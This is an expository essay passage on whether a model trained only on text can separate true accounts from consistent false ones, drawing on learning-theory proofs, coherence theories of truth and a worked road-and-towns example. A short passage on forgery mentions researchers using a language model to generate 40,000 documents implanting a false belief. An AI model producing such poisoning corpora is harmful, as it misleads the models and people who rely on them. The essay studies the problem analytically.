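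### Producing true statements without finding the truth

A learner might also produce new true statements without working out the whole truth. In the theory of language generation, a "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as all the true statements about some world. The learner knows a collection of candidate languages. An adversary secretly picks one as the target and shows the learner an endless series of examples. The learner succeeds if, after some finite number of examples, everything it outputs is new and belongs to the target.

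In *Generation from Noisy Examples*, Raman and Raman (2025) let the adversary insert any finite number of false strings without telling the learner how many or where. They prove that a learner can still succeed for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be put in a numbered list. But the series of examples never ends, so the false strings eventually make up a negligible fraction of it.

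Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* that success is possible for all countable collections if and only if the fraction of false strings shrinks to zero. For example, the adversary could put false strings at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. There would be infinitely many, but only 1,000 among the first million examples, or 0.1%. Success remains possible even if the adversary also leaves out any number of true strings, provided the fraction of false ones still shrinks to zero.

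If the fraction of false strings can stay as high as some constant c, the learner's success depends on the collection of candidate languages. Several of these languages could explain the same series, with at most a fraction c of it false under each one. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that the learner can succeed only if every finite group of languages that fit the same series in this way has infinitely many strings in common. The learner can't tell which language in the group is the target, so the only safe strings are those that belong to all of them.

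Even a low error rate can make success impossible. Suppose there are ten languages, each containing all whole numbers except those with a different final digit. If the adversary lists every whole number in order, about 10% of the examples are false whichever language is the target. No number belongs to all ten languages, so the learner has no safe output if the adversary may use up to 11% false examples. But at c = 0.2, any collection of up to four languages satisfies the condition. Each language can exclude at most 20% of the examples, so at least 20% belong to every language in the collection.

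A learner can also succeed when nearly all the examples are false if every candidate language contains the same infinite set of strings, because it can keep producing strings from that set. The algorithm of Mehrotra and colleagues works similarly. It ranks the candidates by how long the fraction of examples outside each one has stayed below a limit, then chooses new strings that the highest-ranked languages share.

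On a road with endless towns, a learner could follow this strategy by never mentioning C. The distances between the other towns are the same in the true world and the one in which C has moved, so every statement would be correct, but the learner would never find out where C is. Success in this theory is therefore a weaker requirement than recovering the truth.

Mehrotra and colleagues also consider a learner that must eventually cover more than a negligible part of the target language. Under one of their two main definitions, this remains possible for all countable collections if the number of false strings is finite. If there are infinitely many, it can be impossible for some collections, even if the fraction of false strings shrinks to zero. It becomes possible again if the adversary can't show strings from late in the language's standard order too early. These proofs concern ideal learners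 with unlimited time, and they don't show whether or how quickly a neural network would learn.

### The ratio on each topic

Even if a corpus has a low overall error rate, a model trained on it can learn a falsehood when most statements on that topic are false. Suppose a corpus contains a million statements, 99% of them true. Fifty statements give the year a particular bridge opened, and 40 of those give the same wrong year. Those 40 are 0.004% of the corpus, but a model that matched the frequencies of the years in those fifty statements would give the wrong year a probability of 80%.

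When a rule generates the answers, the comparison between reliable and unreliable sources should include only the cases that the rule covers. A corpus could contain mostly correct mathematics and still teach a model a wrong way to expand brackets, if most of its examples of expanding brackets use that method.

True text on other topics might help if it teaches a method that carries over, though Krestnikov's experiment with correct problems from other areas of mathematics gave mixed results. Such text can also make false statements more persuasive. Suppose a source is right 97% of the time overall but consistently wrong about one subject. With five possible false answers, the weighting formula gives its false answer on that subject a weight of 162, the same as its answers on other subjects. If two independent sources with 60% accuracy both gave the true answer, their combined weight would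 be only 56, so the false answer would still outweigh it.

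## Why text alone may not tell a consistent false world from the true one

Suppose two groups of authors, Red and Blue, write about the road with four towns. Red authors put town C at kilometre 50, Blue authors put it at kilometre 60, and each group recomputes all its distances to match. The groups write equally often and in the same style. A learner that reads their texts can work out both accounts, but under certain conditions it can't tell which is true, however much it reads.

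### The proof

Let W₁ be the world in which the Red authors are right and W₂ the world in which the Blue authors are right. Suppose both groups would write the same things in either world, so that any corpus x is exactly as probable in W₁ as in W₂. Bayes' rule gives

P(W₁ | x) = P(x | W₁) × P(W₁) / P(x)

P(W₂ | x) = P(x | W₂) × P(W₂) / P(x)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels everything that depends on x:

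P(W₁ | x) / P(W₂ | x) = P(W₁) / P(W₂)

Reading the corpus leaves the odds unchanged, as in the earlier case of two equally common rules.

The limit also applies to learners that don't use Bayes' rule. Any procedure that reads a corpus and picks which group is right will pick Red with the same probability, q, in both worlds, because each corpus is as probable in W₁ as in W₂. The procedure is therefore correct with probability q in W₁ and 1 − q in W₂. If it is correct 90% of the time in one world, it is correct only 10% of the time in the other. This holds for a neural network of any size, as long as the corpus is its only evidence.

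### The road and its mirror image

A corpus can leave a question open even if it contains no false statements at all. Suppose the road runs from A in the west to D in the east. Its mirror image has A in the east and D in the west, so a town at kilometre x moves to kilometre 90 − x. The four towns then lie at kilometres 90, 60, 40 and 0. The distance between any two towns stays the same, because

|(90 − x) − (90 − y)| = |x − y|

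B and C, for example, are 20 km apart on both roads. A corpus of distances is therefore equally probable on either road, and however many distances it contains, it can't show whether A is west of D. Adding driving times and fuel costs doesn't help, since they depend only on distance.

A sentence about the sun could settle the question. If drivers who leave A for D at dawn have the sun in their eyes, D must be east of A. But this works only for a reader who knows that the sun rises in the east. If "east" and "west" were swapped in every text, including those about the sun, the mirror image would fit again, and the reader would have to look at an actual sunrise to tell which version is true.

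### The premises

The conclusion that a learner must stay undecided between Red and Blue depends on three premises:

- Every corpus is equally probable in both worlds.
- The learner has no evidence apart from the corpus.
- The learner doesn't favour one of the worlds before it starts reading.

A synthetic corpus can satisfy the first premise exactly. The program could write all the texts first, then toss a coin to decide which account to mark as true in the answer key, so the texts would contain no information about the result. Ordinary text hardly ever satisfies the premise, because real events influence what people write in too many ways.

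The second premise fails for a model that can, for example, run a program and see whether it works. A text that claims to report a measurement is not enough, because the claim is still part of the corpus, and Blue authors can also write that they measured the road.

Every learner has some starting bias, so the third premise is rarely exactly true. But the bias helps a learner tell the true world from a consistent false one only if it favours the true world.

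### What a forger has to fake

If C really is at kilometre 50, its position affects bus timetables, delivery charges, fuel receipts and complaints about the walk from B. Authors who place C elsewhere have to fake all of these. Suppose a false account has 200 such consequences and its authors have a 99% chance of getting each one right. The chance that they make no mistakes is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

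Honest authors make mistakes too, so one failed cross-check doesn't expose a forgery. But over many texts, a small difference in the rate of mistakes can expose one. If 1% of honest texts and 2% of forged ones fail a check, and the texts are independent, about 2,000 texts will typically move even odds to around 1,000 to 1.

That calculation assumes the learner has prior information that forgers make more mistakes. If it assigned equal probability to forgers being the more careful group, it would still detect the difference between Red and Blue but would stay at even odds about which was honest. Forgers could plausibly be more careful. Olsson (2002) remarks in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that a well-composed novel may be far more coherent than reality.

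Forgery on this scale used to require many coordinated writers. Slocum and colleagues had a language model write the 40,000 documents they used for a false claim. Faking a claim's consequences therefore takes less human work than it once did, although such documents can still leave some consequences out.

### Would a preference for the simpler world help?

A learner could start by favouring the simpler world. If a world that takes L bits to describe gets a starting probability proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, a world that takes 20 bits fewer is about a million times as probable at the start. When the corpus can't change the odds, this advantage is permanent. But it helps only if the true world is the simpler one, and on this road the false one is simpler, because a town every 30 km takes one number to state and the true positions of 30, 50 and 90 km take three.

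The advantage can also disappear once the learner has to explain the whole corpus. As in the earlier calculation for a mixed corpus, the explanation has to include both accounts and a record of which account each text follows. It also needs one bit to mark which account is true. The total length is the same whether that bit marks Red or Blue, even if one account is much simpler than the other.

A forger can turn the true account of the road into the false one with the short instruction "move C forward by 10 km". This doesn't distinguish the two accounts, because the instruction that reverses the change, "move C back by 10 km", is just as short. Kolmogorov and Levin's symmetry of information theorem makes this general. Describing one account and then how to get the other from it takes the same number of bits in either order, apart from a comparatively small term.

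A preference for simplicity therefore favours the truth only under a further assumption, such as that the real world is simpler than the worlds people invent. Krestnikov similarly notes that "models compress text, not reality". A model that compresses a mixed corpus well has found the patterns in what both groups wrote, whichever group is right.

### The coherence theory of truth

Philosophers have long argued over whether coherence can distinguish truth from fiction. According to a coherence theory of truth, a proposition is true if it fits with a specified set of other propositions. The main rival, the correspondence theory, makes truth depend on objective features of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* explains that some early coherentists took coherence to mean consistency. This can't be right, because two propositions that contradict each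 other can each be consistent with the same set. Later versions require the set to entail the proposition, or the set and the proposition to explain each other.

In *What Is Truth?*, a chapter from 1912, Russell objected to the coherence theory of truth because there is no reason to think only one coherent body of beliefs is possible. A novelist with enough imagination could invent a past for the world that fitted everything we know and was still false. He also used the example of William Stubbs, a bishop of Oxford who died in his bed in 1901. As The Philosophers' Magazine retells it, a story in which Stubbs was hanged could be coherent, and the theory would then have to count it as true.

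Coherentists reply that the specified set must consist of propositions that people believe, and nobody believes the story about the gallows. This may answer Russell, but it doesn't help with the road, because real authors assert both accounts. Requiring the largest or simplest coherent set doesn't help either, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, two sets could do equally well on these criteria.

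It also describes the philosopher Ralph Walker's later version of the objection, which is that an invented set of propositions can include the proposition that people believe it. Similarly, a false corpus can include praise for its own authors' accuracy, so a learner can't choose between Red and Blue by checking which group the texts describe as reliable.

### BonJour's appeal to continuing observation

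Most modern coherentists accept that truth depends on the world and make only the weaker claim that coherence justifies a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes two standard objections to this claim. One is that a system of beliefs could be coherent without any connection to the world. The other is that every coherent system may have equally coherent alternatives that are incompatible with it.

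Laurence BonJour tried to answer both in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) by adding an observation requirement. People constantly form beliefs that they don't infer from other beliefs, as when they look up and see a red car. BonJour required a justified system to treat many such beliefs as reliable, so that it keeps receiving new input that could contradict it. He argued that a system that stays coherent and stable for a long time under these conditions is probably close to the truth.

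New observations can expose a fiction that was completed before they were made. Suppose a new town, E, opens at kilometre 75, and surveyors find that it is 45 km from B and 25 km from C. The Red account puts B and C 20 km apart, so E should be 20 + 25 = 45 km from B, as the surveyors found. The Blue account puts B and C 30 km apart, so E should be 30 + 25 = 55 km from B, which contradicts the survey.

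But if the Blue authors are still writing, they can publish a distance of 15 km from C to E, and their account passes again. The learner then has to know which figure came from the surveyors. BonJour's answer therefore works only for a learner that makes observations itself or has some other reason to trust particular reports. Olsson suspects that the justification in BonJour's theory comes from the observation requirement and that coherence contributes little.

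### When agreement makes a claim more probable

In a 1946 book, the philosopher C. I. Lewis used witnesses to explain why coherence can be persuasive. If several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, the only likely explanation is often that the story is true, since false stories could differ in so many ways. Lewis thought each report still needed some credibility of its own, while BonJour held that independence was enough.

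Olsson proved that Lewis was right if independence has its usual meaning in probability theory. In the simplest case, reports E₁ and E₂ both assert a claim A. They are independent if, once we know whether A is true, one report tells us nothing about whether the other will occur. A report is worthless on its own if it is just as probable when A is false as when A is true. Together, these conditions give

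P(E₁ and E₂ | A) = P(E₁ | A) × P(E₂ | A) = P(E₁ | not A) × P(E₂ | not A) = P(E₁ and E₂ | not A)

Agreement is then equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it isn't evidence for the claim either. Olsson proves the same for reports of two different claims that support each other.

Several reports can make an unlikely claim probable even if each has only a little credibility. Suppose each witness has a 30% chance of making a claim if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Each report then triples the odds that the claim is true. A claim that starts at a probability of 10% rises to 25% after one report, 50% after two and 75% after three.

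The proof depends heavily on its definition of independence. Suppose C is equally likely to be at any of ten positions, and two witnesses have a 10% chance of both knowing the right one. Otherwise, each picks a wrong position at random. A single report that C is at kilometre 50 is no evidence that it is, because a witness names that position with 10% probability whether or not C is there. But both witnesses name it with 10% probability if C is there and only 1.1% if it isn't, so their agreement raises the probability that C is there from 10% to 50%.

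These witnesses don't influence each other, but they break the formal condition because they are either both informed or both ignorant. If the ignorant witnesses read the same wrong map instead of guessing separately, they agree every time. Both name kilometre 50 with a probability of 10% whether or not C is there, so their agreement is again no evidence that C is there. Agreement made the reports more credible in the first case only because the false reports were scattered.

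Michael Huemer, who published an early version of the proof, later decided that other definitions of independence and credibility were better, and showed that they allow coherence to justify a claim. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, argues that such theorems have limited significance for what we are justified in believing. These objections matter less for the Red and Blue corpus, because the first premise there makes the whole corpus equally probable in both worlds. The result therefore doesn't depend on how the individual texts are related.

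### Why no measure of coherence tracks truth

Even when every source is independent and partly reliable, a more coherent story isn't always more probable. Bovens and Hartmann's *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* describes coherence as a property that raises our confidence in what such sources tell us, other things being equal. But *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, also by Bovens and Hartmann, proves that no measure of coherence can rank all possible stories in order of probability, even if the sources are equally reliable in each case.

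To see why, suppose that three witnesses each report one of the three claims in a story. Let x be the probability of a report if its claim is false, divided by its probability if the claim is true, and let a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the starting probabilities that none, one, two or all three of the claims are false. The probability that the whole story is true, given the three reports, is

a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

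The table compares two stories that start out equally likely to be entirely true.

| | Story S | Story T |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 10% | 10% |
| One claim false | 10% | 30% |
| Two claims false | 80% | 0% |
| All three claims false | 0% | 60% |
| Probability that the whole story is true, if x is 0.1 | 85% | 77% |
| Probability that the whole story is true, if x is 0.5 | 29% | 31% |

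Story S is more probable than story T if the witnesses are fairly reliable, but T is more probable if they are less reliable. A measure of coherence depends only on the claims, so it must rank the stories the same way in both cases. The story it ranks higher will therefore be the less probable one at some level of reliability.

Olsson reached a similar conclusion with a different argument, which considers two witnesses who make the same claim. Coherence can still be a useful guide despite these results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which more coherent sets of claims were usually also more probable, under almost all established measures of coherence.

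### Can text show what its words refer to?

So far we have assumed that the learner knows what the texts mean. Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), challenges this assumption too. Putnam showed that one can change what the words in a language refer to without changing which sentences are true. In his example, "cat" refers to cherries in some circumstances and "mat" to trees, but "A cat is on a mat" is true in exactly the same possible situations as before.

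We can do the same with the road. Let "A" refer to town B and "B" to town A. Then let "50 km apart" apply to two towns when the towns that originally had their new names are 50 km apart, and reinterpret every other distance in the same way. The sentence "A and C are 50 km apart" is still true, although it is now about towns B and C. Every other sentence also keeps its truth value. This example changes what the words mean, whereas the mirror-image example changed the road.

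One could add a sentence stating that "A" refers to the town whose residents use that name, but Putnam replies that the words in this sentence can be reinterpreted too. David Lewis objects in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that a causal connection between a town and its name can fix the reference without a sentence describing it. On this view, a language model's words might refer to real towns because the people who wrote its training text had dealings with those towns. But the model still couldn't use this connection to determine which statements about the towns are true.

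Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a similar dispute about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation between linguistic expressions and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on expressions has no way to learn this relation.

In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages without ever seeing what they describe. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It can keep up small talk, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to build a weapon from some sticks, it can't give useful advice. Current chatbots can answer such a question, but unlike the octopus, they have read a great deal about bears and sticks.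 The example therefore shows the limits of a narrow corpus more clearly than those of text in general.

Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn some meaning if its data also contained a connection to the world. William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg and colleagues (2021) examined an intermediate case in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Their learner can find out whether two expressions have the same value, as it might from a line of code asserting that 2 + 3 equals 5. They proved that this is enough to reproduce the equivalences between expressions if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. If values can change with context, as a variable's can, the task may be impossible for any algorithm.

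A year later, Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen reached a more optimistic result in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. They assume that speakers try to be informative and avoid wasting words. Someone who has just written that B and C are 20 km apart is then unlikely to add that they are less than 50 km apart, because that already follows. Merrill and colleagues proved that a model that had learned the probabilities of such text perfectly would contain enough information to determine which sentences entail which others.

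The two results suggest that text can reveal a lot about how sentences are related, at least under strong assumptions. But these relations are the same whichever account of the road is true. "C is at kilometre 60" entails that C is 30 km from B, even if C is at kilometre 50. A model could learn everything that both accounts entail and still have no evidence about which is true.

### How much outside evidence is enough?

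A single anchor, or independently verified statement, can be enough to tell which of two worlds is true. If a trustworthy survey shows that A and C are 50 km apart, it rules out the Blue world and every Blue statement that depends on C's position. Even an imperfect survey helps. One that gives the correct one of the two distances 95% of the time moves even odds to 19 to 1, and a second, independent survey that agrees moves them to 361 to 1.

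An anchor can't help distinguish the two worlds if it is the same in both. Both accounts put A and B 30 km apart, so a survey that confirms this distance is equally probable in either world and leaves the odds unchanged, as would a million confirmed facts of this kind. One compass reading at A would be enough to distinguish the mirror-image roads, but even a complete survey of distances would not. A forger who knows which facts readers can check can tell the truth about those and lie only about the rest.

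With more than two candidate worlds, the learner may need more anchors. If each anchor answers a yes/no question, m anchors can produce only 2ᵐ different patterns of answers. To give each of k worlds its own pattern, 2ᵐ must be at least k, so the learner needs at least

m = log₂ k

answers, rounded up to a whole number, to be sure of identifying the true world in every case. That is 4 answers for ten worlds, 10 for a thousand and 20 for a million.

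This minimum can be reached only if each question splits the remaining worlds about evenly. Suppose C could be at any of 1,000 positions. Asking whether it lies in the first half of the road, then in the first half of what remains, and so on, finds it in 10 questions. Asking about one position at a time could take 999. But a question can have more than two answers. If all the positions are at different distances from A, measuring C's distance from A once is enough.

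The number of candidate worlds depends on which claims must be true or false together. If Red is either right about everything or wrong about everything, one anchor settles every question on which the groups disagree. But if the groups disagree about 20 unrelated subjects, and either could be right about each, there are 2²⁰ possible worlds, just over a million, and the learner needs 20 anchors, one for each subject. Cross-checks between subjects reduce the number of anchors needed, because one verified fact can then rule out false claims about several subjects.

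Anchors also can't identify a world that isn't among the candidates. If both Red and Blue were wrong about C, a survey could show this, but the learner would have to get C's true position from the survey. Charikar and colleagues point out that unverified data can't reduce the amount of verified data a learner needs unless the learner assumes something about the unverified data. They assume that a significant fraction of it is real.
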